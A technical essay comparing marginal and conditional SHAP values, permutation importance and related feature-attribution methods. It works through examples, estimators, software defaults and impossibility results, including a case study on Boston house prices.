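Conditional SHAP gives X₂ a value of ¼ because somebody who learns only that X₂ = 1 can predict the output with certainty. The ¼ is wrong as an effect of the input X₂, but it is a causal claim only if the reader interprets it as one. Rozenfeld's conclusion that conditional SHAP is fundamentally unsound because it treats correlation as causation is therefore too strong.

### Why the axioms do not prevent this

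The result seems to conflict with the rule that Shapley values give an unused feature zero. Sundararajan and Najmi had already noticed this problem, as Janzing and colleagues acknowledge, and had explained it by distinguishing the model f, which takes feature values, from the set function v, which takes a set of present features.

Shapley's axioms are about the value function v. The dummy axiom gives player i zero attribution if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S. With conditional draws, adding X₂ to the empty set raises v from ½ to 1, so X₂ isn't a dummy player, even though f doesn't use it. This violates no axiom, but the dummy axiom guarantees zero only for players that add nothing to v, and the user wants that guarantee for features that f doesn't use.

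With marginal draws, the two conditions agree. If f ignores feature i, its output is the same whether the feature takes its value from the case or a random one. Then v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, so the attribution is zero.

Sundararajan and Najmi saw the same thing in a linear model of disease progression, trained on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model ignored seven of the ten features, but conditional SHAP gave all seven non-zero attributions. Part of these attributions may come from the crude estimate of the conditional distribution, which averaged over patients with matching or similar values.

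They worry that conditional SHAP could mislead fairness audits. If a lender makes sure that its model doesn't use a protected trait, the method can still credit that trait, and the reader may conclude that the model uses it. But *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) reports that Adler and colleagues value methods that detect indirect influence, such as when a trait affects the decision through a proxy, while Merrick and Taly regard credit for an unused feature as paradoxical. An auditor searching for proxies may well find the ¼ credited to X₂ useful, but she would be wrong to take it as evidence that f uses X₂.

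### Permutation as an intervention

Permutation importance is an intervention of the same kind. In the notation of the graph, the analyst sets Xⱼ to a random value u drawn from the feature's marginal distribution and leaves the other inputs alone. The expected score is

E over u of E[L(Y, f(X)) | do(Xⱼ = u)] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

Suppose the outcome Y in the example with two equal features is X₁ itself, so the model predicts it perfectly. Shuffling X₁ gives half the cases the wrong value, each with a squared error of 1, so X₁ scores ½. Shuffling X₂ changes nothing, so X₂ scores 0, as it did under marginal SHAP. Conditional importance would be zero for both features, as it is for any exact copies.

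Separating the model's inputs from the real features also explains why it can make sense to compare the model's output for a shuffled case with the original case's outcome. If shuffling changes only the record, the person it describes and her outcome stay the same.

On the causal account, the cases that Hooker and colleagues object to are a valid part of the experiment. Setting one input while leaving the others unchanged will sometimes produce a row of data describing something that doesn't exist, such as a pregnant man.

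However, the derivation guarantees only that the score describes how f responds to its inputs, not that f responds sensibly to inputs unlike its training data. Simulations by Hooker and colleagues show that random forests often don't. Blöbaum and Minorics, two of the three researchers behind the 2019 paper, later conceded that this is a problem for marginal SHAP. Their 2023 paper with Taufiq, *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, keeps the causal definition but restricts it to inputs that resemble the data.

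### Earlier versions of the idea

Janzing and colleagues write that an earlier paper, *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016), contains all their ideas, at least implicitly. It proposed a family of measures called QII, but appeared before SHAP and so couldn't discuss SHAP's definition.

Their main example is a moving company that uses software to help with hiring. The inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, which are correlated with each other and with the hiring decisions. Which of them the software uses matters legally, because the company could defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity. An analyst observes that the software approves 20 percent of women. She replaces each woman's gender with a random value, and the number approved stays the same. When she randomizes lifting ability instead, the hiring of women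 rises by 20 percent. She concludes that lifting ability influences the decisions about women more than gender does, which she couldn't have learned from the correlations alone.

In general, the influence of input i on a quantity of interest Q is

ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X with input i replaced by an independent random value)

Q can be the decision about one person, the approval rate of a group, or the difference between two groups' approval rates. If Q is the model's accuracy, the formula gives permutation importance.

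Changing one input at a time can miss an input's influence. Suppose a classifier returns yes only for people who are both old and rich. For someone young and poor, changing either input alone leaves the result at no. Datta and colleagues found the same problem in a classifier trained on a standard data set that records whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. For more than half of the 19,537 people they examined, no single input had any influence. They therefore replace whole sets of inputs, drawing the new values jointly, and combine the results with the Shapley formula.

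Sundararajan and Najmi describe the method as drawing each input separately, but the definition in the 2016 paper draws them from their joint distribution. The difference matters, because with joint draws QII for an individual's score is the same thing as marginal SHAP. Take the high earner who owns a home and scores 78. Replacing her income alone lowers the expected score by 14 points, replacing her housing alone lowers it by 9, and replacing both lowers it by 19.8. The Shapley formula gives

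φ(income) = ½ × 14 + ½ × (19.8 − 9) = 12.4

φ(housing) = ½ × 9 + ½ × (19.8 − 14) = 7.4

These are the marginal SHAP values described earlier. QII starts with all the applicant's values and removes them, while SHAP starts with none and adds them, so both compute the same averages in opposite order. Datta and colleagues also allow the replacement to be a constant, which turns the method into a comparison with a fixed baseline.

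Jerome Friedman had already used the marginal average for partial dependence plots in 2001. The height of his curve at x is v({j}) when xⱼ = x. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that Friedman's formula is identical to Pearl's back-door adjustment.

Zhao and Hastie use the identity more ambitiously than Janzing and colleagues, to learn how the real outcome would change if someone changed the real feature. For this, the model has to predict well, the other features have to block every back-door path between the feature and the outcome, and none of them can be an effect of the feature. In one example, they plot house prices in 506 areas around Boston against air pollution. To read the curve causally, they have to assume that pollution doesn't cause any of the other predictors, such as the crime rate, and that no unmeasured common cause remains.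 Nobody can check the second assumption from the data. Janzing and colleagues don't need such assumptions because they ask only about the model's output, whose causes are all known.

### The experiments

Janzing and colleagues also compared the two value functions numerically. They used linear models, f(x) = α₀ + Σ αⱼxⱼ, for which they could write down what they regard as the true attribution of each feature, its coefficient times its distance from the mean:

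αⱼ (xⱼ − E[Xⱼ])

The first experiment had three normally distributed features with a random covariance matrix. One coefficient was zero and the other two were random. Janzing and colleagues computed marginal SHAP with the SHAP package and conditional SHAP with the R package shapr. They used samples of 1,000 cases and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. A second version had ten features, three of them with coefficients of zero.

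The last experiment used 10,299 records, each with 561 features, from smartphones that people carried during everyday activities. In each of 1,000 runs, Janzing and colleagues picked four features at random, trained a linear model to predict one from the other three, and explained the model's output for a random record. Here shapr had to estimate the conditional distribution by giving more weight to similar records.

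They present the results as evidence that marginal SHAP is the better choice, because its values came closer to the true attribution. In the simulations with normally distributed features, it was most precise for features with a coefficient of zero.

But these results were almost inevitable, because in a linear model, adding feature j to any set of present features changes the marginal value function by exactly αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]). The "true" attribution is therefore the same as the marginal SHAP value, and marginal SHAP's only error comes from estimating the mean. With 1,000 independent cases, that estimate is typically off by about 3 percent of the feature's standard deviation. The coefficient multiplies this error, so the error is zero for a feature the model doesn't use. With the smartphone data, the SHAP values came from the first 1,000 records and the true mean from all of them, so the error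 reflects the difference between those two averages.

In the example with two equal features, the same standard gives 1 × (1 − ½) = ½ to X₁ and 0 to X₂, so using it assumes the answer in dispute. The experiments illustrate that the two definitions can disagree on real, correlated data, but they can't establish which one to prefer. An independent test would need a standard that doesn't already favour either definition, such as whether engineers find planted bugs faster with one kind of attribution than with the other.

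### Equal roles and unequal credit

Sundararajan and Najmi raised a complaint about symmetry that also applies to marginal SHAP. Let f = x₁ + x₂, where the features are independent and each is 1 or 2. X₁ is 2 with probability p, and X₂ is 2 with probability q. At (2, 2) the attributions are 1 − p and 1 − q. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, X₁ gets 0.1 and X₂ gets 0.9, although the model treats them identically and their values are equal. A reader might wrongly conclude that the model gives X₂ nine times as much weight as X₁.

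Janzing and colleagues reply that the difference makes sense because the attributions explain why the output deviates from its average. X₁ averages 1.9, so a value of 2 is hardly unusual, while X₂ averages 1.1, so a value of 2 is well above its average. If a value were exactly average, we would say it contributed nothing to the deviation. They add that the set function isn't symmetric either, since knowing only that X₁ = 2 gives an expected output of 3.1, while knowing only that X₂ = 2 gives 3.9.

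The reply seems right. Even for a single baseline, Sundararajan and Najmi require symmetry only when the two features have equal baseline values. They note in the same paper that averaging over many baselines preserves symmetry only if the baseline distribution is symmetric in the two features, which it isn't here. The example also doesn't support conditional SHAP, because conditional SHAP gives the same attributions when features are independent.

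### Function evaluation under a causal name

A sceptic could accept the whole derivation and still find the causal language inflated. The expression E[f(x_S, X_N∖S)] contains no do(), and anyone who has the program can fill in the values, run it and average the outputs. There is no unknown effect to discover and no confounder to adjust for. On this view, calling the calculation an intervention only adds the suggestion that SHAP reveals causes in the world.

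Marginal and conditional SHAP both evaluate a function: they run f on many inputs and average the outputs. This is why marginal SHAP needs no causal assumptions about the world, but it gives no reason to prefer either method. The causal interpretation does give a reason, because only the marginal average is the effect of setting the inputs. *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (2020) similarly observes that applying do() here "appears to be trivial" but changes what the resulting Shapley values mean.

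The complaint about the name is harder to answer, because the SHAP library calls marginal SHAP "interventional" without saying what the intervention changes. Sarpong and Commey describe marginal SHAP as the natural choice for debugging and causal reasoning, implicitly assuming that the features can be set independently. This is true of the fields of a form but often false of real features, since nobody can have thirty years of work experience at the age of 25. For this reason, *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) abandons the separation of inputs from real features and accounts for the fact that a change in one feature may cause a change in another.

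Suppose the bank's model also used savings. If a tenant falsely ticks "owns a home", only the housing field changes, which is exactly the intervention in marginal SHAP. If she actually buys a house, she may spend her savings on it, which would change the savings field too.

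## How correlation changes SHAP values

Marginal and conditional SHAP put different value functions into the same Shapley formula:

| Version | v(S) | Where the absent features come from |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional SHAP | E[f(X) \| X_S = x_S] | their distribution given the present features |
| Marginal SHAP | E[f(x_S, X_N∖S)] | their joint distribution, whatever the present features are |

In their 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation and used the marginal expectation as an approximation. They also gave a shortcut for linear models, which is to run the model once with the absent features set to their means instead of averaging many outputs. When features are correlated, the marginal approximation can be very inaccurate, and we can calculate the error for a linear model.

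### Two correlated features

Let f(x) = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r. Someone who knows only x₁ should expect X₂ to be rx₁, and the reverse holds for x₂. The value functions are then:

| Present features | v, marginal | v, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ | b₁x₁ | b₁x₁ + b₂rx₁ |
| X₂ | b₂x₂ | b₂x₂ + b₁rx₂ |
| Both | b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ | b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ |

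With the marginal values, X₁ adds b₁x₁ whether it joins first or second, so marginal SHAP gives b₁x₁ to the first feature and b₂x₂ to the second. The correlation drops out. With the conditional values, the order matters:

φ₁ = ½ (b₁x₁ + b₂rx₁) + ½ (b₁x₁ − b₁rx₂) = b₁x₁ + (r/2)(b₂x₁ − b₁x₂)

φ₂ = b₂x₂ + (r/2)(b₁x₂ − b₂x₁)

The last terms are equal in size and opposite in sign, so the conditional SHAP values are the marginal ones with some amount moved from one feature to the other.

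Suppose the model uses only the first feature, so b = (1, 0), and r is 0.9. At x = (2, 2), marginal SHAP gives 2 and 0, while conditional SHAP gives 1.1 and 0.9, assigning 45 percent of the credit to the second feature, which the model doesn't use.

The transfer can occur even when there is no credit to share. At x = (0, 1) the same model outputs 0, exactly its average, and marginal SHAP gives both features zero. Conditional SHAP gives −0.45 and 0.45, because the expected output given x₂ = 1 is 0.9, and learning that x₁ = 0 lowers it to 0. The transfer is zero whenever b₂x₁ = b₁x₂, even if the correlation is strong. This happens, for instance, when the features have equal coefficients and equal values.

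Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, extended the calculation to any number of normally distributed features. The attributions are the coefficients times a matrix times the distances of the features from their means. The matrix depends only on the covariances, so the analyst can compute it once and reuse it for every case. Computing it takes a lot of computation when there are many features, because each additional feature doubles the number of subsets. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) applies the same formula to a linear approximation of a nonlinear model and uses the exact result to reduce sampling noise in the estimates for the nonlinear model.

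Chen and colleagues tried their method on f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the point (1, 1, 1). With independent features, the attributions are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.9, the formula above gives them 2.45 and 2.55, so a feature with a coefficient of 3 looks barely more important than one with a coefficient of 2. They found that estimates from a random sample of subsets converge more slowly as the correlation rises. When the features of a linear model are independent, a feature adds the same amount in every joining order, so one order is enough. When features are correlated, the amount can vary with the order, so the estimate depends on which orders are sampled.

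### Credit among copies

Now let m features be identical and let the model use only one of them, f(x) = x₁. Any copy determines x₁, so the conditional v(S) equals the full output once S contains at least one copy. The first copy to join therefore gets all the credit. Each copy comes first in 1/m of the joining orders, so conditional SHAP gives each copy 1/m of the credit. Marginal SHAP gives all the credit to x₁, the copy the model uses.

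This dilution can change a ranking. If an applicant's income raises her score by 20 points and her age, which is independent of income, raises it by 5, income ranks first. When the income credit is split among ten copies, each gets 2 points and age ranks first instead. Conditional importance gives every copy zero.

Inexact copies also get credit. *WeightedSHAP* (2022) derives closed-form contributions for linear models with clusters of equally correlated, normally distributed features. If the model uses only one of ten features with pairwise correlations of 0.9, and all ten have the same value in the case being explained, the used feature gets 13 percent of the credit and each of the nine others gets almost 10 percent.

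Chen and colleagues used health records from 25,535 people in a US national survey to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they computed conditional SHAP values, they added a fifth feature, body mass index, which the model did not use. Body mass index received a nonzero value, and the importance of the other features fell. Conditional SHAP values therefore depend on which features the analyst includes in the explanation, even if the model doesn't use some of them.

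Marginal SHAP is unstable in another way. Recall the bank that recorded income twice and the three linear models that make the same prediction for every real applicant. For someone whose income is one unit above average, the attributions to the two columns are:

| Coefficients | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| 3 and −2 | 3 and −2 | ½ and ½ |

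Conditional SHAP averages the model's output only over cases that can occur, so two models that agree on all such cases get the same attributions. Marginal SHAP also evaluates the models on cases that cannot occur, where they may disagree, so their attributions can differ.

Retraining can therefore change marginal SHAP sharply with almost no change in the predictions. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.99. One training run produces the model f(x) = x₁ and the next produces f(x) = x₂. Each model's outputs have a standard deviation of 1, and the two models' outputs typically differ by about 0.14. At (2, 2), the marginal attributions change from 2 and 0 to 0 and 2, while the conditional ones change only from 1.01 and 0.99 to 0.99 and 1.01.

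The training method affects how often this happens. The lasso is a regression that pushes many coefficients to zero, and Chen and colleagues explain that it tends to pick a few features from each correlated group. The elastic net adds a penalty on the squares of the coefficients, which spreads the weight across the group. Marginal SHAP values then spread out too, because they follow the coefficients.

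### What the software computes

KernelSHAP works with any model. It estimates the attributions in three steps:

1. Choose many sets S of present features.
2. For each set, copy the absent features from the rows of a background data set, run the model on every resulting case and average the outputs.
3. Fit a weighted linear regression that predicts these averages from which features were present. Its coefficients are the attributions.

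Lundberg and Lee proved that the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values if the regression includes all sets and a set of s features out of n has the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size. With four features, a set of one or three has a weight of 0.25 and a set of two has 0.125. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the attributions to add up correctly.

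Step 2 does not condition on the present features, so KernelSHAP estimates marginal SHAP. The analyst still has to choose the background or accept a default. ModelOriented's R package kernelshap defaults to a random sample of 200 rows from the cases being explained, or all of them if there are fewer than 200. With this default, an analyst who explains only the refused applicants compares each of them with other refused applicants.

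TreeSHAP is a faster algorithm for decision trees and models built from many trees. Its interventional mode computes marginal SHAP from a background data set. Its path-dependent mode needs no background data. It sends the case down the tree, and where the tree splits on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training cases that took each one.

The path-dependent mode is often described as a way to account for correlation, but what it computes depends on how the tree is built. Suppose the bank's scores come from a single tree that splits on income first and then on housing. If only income is present, the high earner goes down the high-income branch, where 80 percent of the training cases own a home. The result is 74.4, the conditional value. If only housing is present, the algorithm gives the two income branches equal weight, because half the applicants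 have a high income. The result is 64, the marginal value. A tree that splits on housing first gives the same score to every applicant but reverses the two treatments. For the high earner who owns a home, the attributions are:

| Method | Income | Housing |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 12.4 | 7.4 |
| Conditional SHAP | 10.9 | 8.9 |
| Path-dependent, income split first | 15.1 | 4.7 |
| Path-dependent, housing split first | 8.2 | 11.6 |

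All four pairs sum to 19.8. Neither path-dependent result lies between the marginal and conditional ones, and the more important feature differs between the two trees. A user reported the same kind of asymmetry in the GitHub thread *TreeSHAP is not exact*. The algorithm gave two features unequal importance, although the single tree and the data set were both symmetric in them. In a model with hundreds of trees that split in different orders, some of these differences may cancel, but this is not guaranteed.

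According to the current documentation, SHAP defaults to "auto", which selects the interventional mode if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent mode if she doesn't. Version 0.47 introduced this setting in March 2025. The default was previously called "interventional", but according to the older documentation, SHAP already defaulted to the path-dependent mode when the user provided no data, so mostly just the label changed. By contrast, the tree explainer in the shapiq library defaults to the path-dependent mode.

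The names of the settings also changed, in line with the causal argument. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), the tree explainer had a setting called feature_dependence="independent" in January 2019. The equivalent setting is now feature_perturbation="interventional", and its documentation cites Janzing and colleagues. The setting was first presented as an assumption about the data but is now presented as a choice about what to measure. A comment in the GitHub thread, apparently by the library's author, explains the default the same way.

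Neither mode of TreeSHAP computes conditional SHAP, so an analyst who wants it has to estimate the conditional distributions with other software.

### Estimating the conditional version

Conditional importance needs the distribution of each feature given all the others. Conditional SHAP needs a distribution for every way of dividing the features into present and absent, which makes 1,022 distributions for ten features and over a million for twenty. Knockoffs can't supply these because they only substitute for a feature given all the others, so the package by Burk and colleagues allows knockoffs for conditional importance but not for conditional Shapley values.

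Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, proposed several estimators that later software adopted.

The Gaussian method assumes that the features are jointly normal. It estimates their means and covariances once, and from these a standard formula gives the distribution of any absent features given any present ones:

mean = μ_A + Σ_AP Σ_PP⁻¹ (x_P − μ_P)

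Here A stands for the absent features, P stands for the present ones, and Σ_AP contains the covariances between the two groups. With two standard normal features, the conditional mean is the rx₁ used earlier. The analyst draws the absent features from the conditional distribution, runs the model on each draw and averages the outputs.

The copula method applies the same formula to the features' normal scores and converts the draws back. It can handle skewed features such as income, but still assumes that the dependence between features is Gaussian.

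The empirical method, also called the kernel method, makes no assumption about the form of the features' distribution. It takes values for the absent features from real rows and gives more weight to rows whose present features resemble those of the case being explained.

Other researchers have added more flexible estimators. Conditional inference trees group the training cases by their present features and draw absent values from the same group, a method that also works for categorical features. Frye and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress cases and reconstruct them. Vine copulas build the joint distribution from many two-feature pieces, each of which can have its own form.

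The empirical method can fail when there is too little data, as an extreme version shows. Suppose the analyst averages only over rows that match the case exactly on the present features, and every value in the data is unique, as is typical of precise measurements. Any one feature then identifies the case, so v(S) equals f(x) for every non-empty S. The features behave like identical copies, so each gets an equal share of the credit whatever the model does. Even a column of customer numbers would get the same share as the other features.

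Giving more weight to similar rows avoids this, but the analyst has to decide how quickly the weights should fall as rows become less similar. If they fall too quickly, the attributions move towards equal shares. If they hardly fall, every row counts about the same and the method returns marginal SHAP. The choice is harder with more features because fewer rows are close to the case on all of them. If the features are independent and a tenth of the rows are close on each one, only one row in 10,000 is close on four.

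The Gaussian method doesn't run out of similar rows, but it has to invert the covariance matrix of the present features, which is impossible with exact copies and unreliable with near-copies. Since May 2026, SHAP's explainer for linear models has warned users when this matrix is singular. The Gaussian method is also wrong if the features aren't normally distributed, and its estimates can't be checked on real data because the true conditional values are unknown. *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations* (2021) therefore compares estimators on simulated normal features and a linear model, where the exact values are available. This test favors the Gaussian method because its assumption holds there.

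### Global Shapley importance

SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), which Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2020, applies the Shapley formula to the model's loss. Its value function is the improvement in loss from knowing the features in S:

v(S) = E[L(Y, f_∅)] − E[L(Y, f_S(X))]

Here f_S is the average output given the present features and f_∅ is the average output given none. The averages can be marginal or conditional, so SAGE has the same two versions as SHAP.

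Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, compared them on the model f(x) = 2x₁ + x₃, which doesn't use x₂, a feature that has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. This variant of SAGE uses squared loss and replaces the outcome Y with the model's output, so it divides up the variance of the output. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a feature makes the predictions more accurate.

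For the conditional version, x₁ explains a variance of 4 if it joins before x₂. On its own, x₂ explains 0.8² × 4 = 2.56, which leaves 1.44 for x₁ if it joins second. So

Ψ₁ = ½ × 4 + ½ × 1.44 = 2.72

Ψ₂ = ½ × 2.56 + ½ × 0 = 1.28

The marginal version gives 4 and 0. The conditional score of x₂ differed significantly from zero in all 60 simulated data sets of 500 cases each, and the marginal score did so in 5 percent of them. The model doesn't use x₂ at all, so this example contradicts Gnasso's description of the conditional score as a valid statement of how the model uses its features.

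### Confidence intervals and joining orders

SAGE's original software reported intervals around its scores, but Burk and colleagues leave them out of their statistical tests because nobody had established how often they contain the true value. Gnasso supplies intervals for the conditional version. The method divides the data into three parts and, for each part, fits a Gaussian copula to the other two. It then estimates each case's contribution to the score from 30 random orders of adding the features and 20 draws of the absent features. Squaring the error of an average over 20 draws would overstate the loss because the average is noisy, so the method splits the draws into two halves and multiplies the errors of their two averages. The noise then cancels on average. The interval is the mean contribution plus or minus about two standard errors.

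With independent features and 500 cases, the 95 percent intervals contained the true value in 91 to 96 percent of simulations. Correlation made them much less reliable. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, their intervals contained the true value only 73 and 68 percent of the time. In a separate run at the same correlation, more data made this worse:

| Cases | Coverage for x₁ | Spread of the estimates | Average standard error |
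|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 76% | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 62% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| 2,000 | 46% | 0.46 | 0.15 |

The standard error shrinks as it should, but the estimates hardly become more precise. Gnasso attributes this to the conditional distribution, which is almost degenerate at such a high correlation, and argues that the estimator is consistent because its average error disappears. But a consistent estimator's estimates must also concentrate around the true value, and a spread that stays at 0.46 is not evidence that they do.

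The small number of joining orders is a more likely cause. The model in this test was f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃, so x₁ explains a variance of 8.41 if it joins before x₂ and 0.76 if it joins after. The score therefore depends heavily on how many of the sampled orders put x₁ before x₂. If each of the three parts uses one set of 30 orders for all its cases, as the estimator's formula suggests, sampling the orders alone produces a spread of about 0.40, however many cases there are. Combining this with the standard errors in the table gives predicted total spreads of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.43, close to the observed ones.

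If this explanation is right, the problem is easier to fix than Gnasso supposes. Gnasso recommends reporting one score for a group of highly correlated features, or estimating the standard error by resampling. Pairing each joining order with its reverse would put x₁ before x₂ in exactly half the orders and remove this source of error for the pair. Using more orders would also help. Gnasso notes that the error from sampling orders becomes negligible with at least as many orders as cases, but used only 30 orders for 500 or more cases. Results differed little in a check with 15 and 60 orders, but the features in that check were independent, so the order didn't matter.

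Modeling the dependence incorrectly also causes errors. Gnasso simulated two features that were more strongly dependent at low values than at high ones, a pattern a Gaussian copula can't represent, and coverage for them was 80 and 88 percent.

These errors matter when the method is applied to real data. In a model of concrete strength with eight features, Gnasso found all eight significant. The estimate for the concrete's age was 19 times its standard error, so age would still be significant after a large correction. The estimate for ash was only 4.2 times its standard error. If that error were too small by a factor of three, as in the worst simulation, ash would no longer be significant.

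## Whether an explanation should follow the model or the data

Marginal and conditional SHAP disagree because they satisfy different rules, both of which sound reasonable. Marginal SHAP satisfies the unused-feature rule, under which a feature the model doesn't use gets zero attribution. Conditional SHAP satisfies the agreement rule, under which two models get the same attributions if their outputs match for every input that can occur. No method can satisfy both rules and efficiency, which requires the attributions to sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output.

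### Why the rules conflict

The example with two equal features proves this. X₁ always equals X₂, and each is 0 or 1 with probability ½. We explain the outputs of the models f = x₁ and g = x₂ at (1, 1), where both output 1. Both models have an average output of ½.

1. The models agree at (0, 0) and (1, 1), the only inputs that can occur. By the agreement rule, they get the same attributions.
2. Model g doesn't use x₁, so x₁ gets zero in g, and therefore also in f.
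3. Model f doesn't use x₂, so x₂ gets zero in f.
4. The attributions for f sum to zero, but efficiency requires ½.

The argument does not depend on the Shapley formula, so no other way of dividing credit avoids the problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a closely related result, that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear. That theorem concerns rankings, not amounts of credit, but its proof also uses the fact that equally good models can rely on different features.

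The proof requires exact copies, which are rare. If two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.99, as in the earlier retraining example, every combination can occur in principle, so the agreement rule no longer applies to f and g. The practical problem remains, though. When retraining turns f into g, marginal SHAP and any other method that satisfies efficiency and the unused-feature rule must move all the credit from one feature to the other, even for a customer whose score hasn't changed.

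Giving up efficiency avoids the conflict. Conditional importance satisfies both rules, because redrawing an unused feature doesn't change the model's output and every redrawn case can occur. But it must then assign zero importance to both copies of a duplicated feature, as it did for the bank that recorded income twice.

The choice between the rules depends on what we take the model to be. If it is a program that accepts any input, f and g are different models, because they can give different outputs when a clerk at the bank mistypes x₁. If it is only a way of turning real cases into predictions, f and g are the same model written in two ways, and there is no fact about which copy of the feature it uses. Taufiq and colleagues lean towards the second view and argue that we should characterise a model mainly by its behaviour on the data.

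The agreement rule covers all inputs that can occur, not just those near the case being explained. Bilodeau and colleagues show in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that two models can be identical in a neighbourhood and still get very different attributions there. This is unsurprising when the method compares the output with an average over the whole population.

### The price of each choice

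Conditional SHAP keeps the agreement rule and gives credit to features the model does not use. Taufiq and colleagues measured how often this reverses a ranking, using the model f = x₁ and two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.85. They explained 500 cases, and conditional SHAP ranked the unused x₂ first in more than 30 percent of them.

The formula for two correlated features predicts this figure. With correlation r, it gives x₁ − (r/2)x₂ to the used feature and (r/2)x₂ to the unused one. The unused feature has the larger attribution whenever x₁ lies between 0 and rx₂, which happens with probability arcsin(r)/π. This probability is 17 percent when r = 0.5 and 32 percent when r = 0.85. As r approaches 1, it rises to 50 percent, and the ranking becomes no better than chance.

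Marginal SHAP keeps the unused-feature rule, and its attributions depend on what the model does in cases that never occur. Return to the two equal binary features and consider the models

g(x) = x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂)

The bracket is zero for every real case, so all these models output x₁, whatever the value of c. But marginal SHAP multiplies each coefficient by the feature's distance from its mean, which at (1, 1) is ½. The attributions are therefore ½ + c/2 and −c/2:

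| c | Model | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | x₂ | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| 0 | x₁ | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| 10 | 11x₁ − 10x₂ | 5.5 and −5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

With c = 10, the explanation contains two large opposing effects, although the output is only ½ above its average. No amount of data can distinguish between values of c, because the models differ only at (0, 1) and (1, 0). The value depends on the training procedure, which may favour small coefficients. A developer can also deliberately make marginal explanations misleading by changing how the model behaves where there is no data.

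### House prices around Boston

Large opposing effects can also arise unintentionally. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted several models to the Boston-area house prices that Zhao and Hastie also used, with 13 features. The most accurate was a linear regression with pairwise interactions, which explained 92 percent of the variance on test data. Thirteen features form 78 pairs, so if the regression included every pair, it had 91 coefficients to fit to about 400 training cases. With so many coefficients for so few cases, a regression can easily contain large terms that cancel out on real cases but not on other inputs.

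Shuffling ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised the squared error by about 220. Prices are in thousands of dollars and have a variance of 84, so the model did far worse on the shuffled cases than if it had predicted the average price everywhere. When the researchers used their percentile method to restrict the shuffling to plausible values, the increase fell to 0.72. The increase for the crime rate fell from about 95 to 0.65, and highway access (RAD) and the property tax rate (TAX) became the most important features.

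Restricted scores are lower in any case, but in a linear model without interactions, a fall from 220 to 0.72 would mean that the other features predict 99.7 percent of the variance of ZN, which is implausible for a zoning rule. Most of the fall probably comes from removing extrapolation. This is consistent with the model's predictions, which had a long, heavy tail under free shuffling that the restriction cut off.

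The size of the remaining score is much less certain. With knockoffs in place of shuffled residuals, ZN still scored 54. Both methods have the same theoretical guarantee if the features have a Gaussian copula, so a 75-fold disagreement suggests that the features don't have one. ZN is zero in most of the areas, and tied values have no unique position on a normal scale.

The SHAP values were stranger. For one area, which the paper calls house 63, the real price was 8.8 (in thousands of dollars) and the model predicted 6.0, but TAX got a SHAP value of 448. The attributions have to sum to the prediction minus the average price of about 22.5, which is roughly −16.5, so the other twelve features together must get about −465. One of the outputs that SHAP averaged to get these values was −1,000, or minus one million dollars. Across all the areas, the SHAP values for RAD ranged from about −400 to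 just under 10.

Borgonovo and colleagues conclude that the SHAP values are unreliable, but the values may accurately describe the function, since the model does output −1,000 for some combination of inputs. An engineer could take the 448 as a warning that the model contains huge terms that cancel out, but it doesn't help a resident understand why the model gives her area a low price.

The random forest's scores were much less affected. A forest predicts averages of training prices, so it can't output minus one million dollars for any input. But in the ten-feature simulation by Hooker and colleagues, where the true relationship was linear, the forest had the inflated scores. An analyst therefore can't tell from the type of model alone whether shuffling is safe.

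The paper reports that extrapolation had a low impact on the neural network, but also that shuffling inflated the importance of TAX and RAD. Shuffling gave RAD a score about four times as high as the percentile method did and three times as high as knockoffs did. Both claims can be true if "low impact" refers to the ranking, since all three methods put RAD and TAX first, followed by the number of rooms and the share of poorer residents. The fourfold gap for RAD is also weak evidence of extrapolation, because a linear model would show the same gap without extrapolation if the other features predicted three-quarters of RAD's variance.

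The network's root mean squared error of 12 also looks wrong. If the network explains 85 percent of a variance of 84, as claimed, the unexplained part is about 12.6, so the 12 is probably the mean squared error.

### The positions

Janzing and colleagues think an explanation should follow the model, because they want to know what happens to the output when someone sets an input. Rozenfeld agrees, and argues that conditional SHAP is flawed in principle, while marginal SHAP has practical problems that come from sparse data or poor extrapolation and that analysts can at least partly fix.

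Better data would only partly solve marginal SHAP's problem. It would help with the Boston model, where unusual combinations of tax rates and highway access could exist, but not with exact copies, because no data could determine c. The proof also shows that every efficient method that follows the unused-feature rule has this problem, so it is as much a matter of principle as the credit that conditional SHAP gives to unused features.

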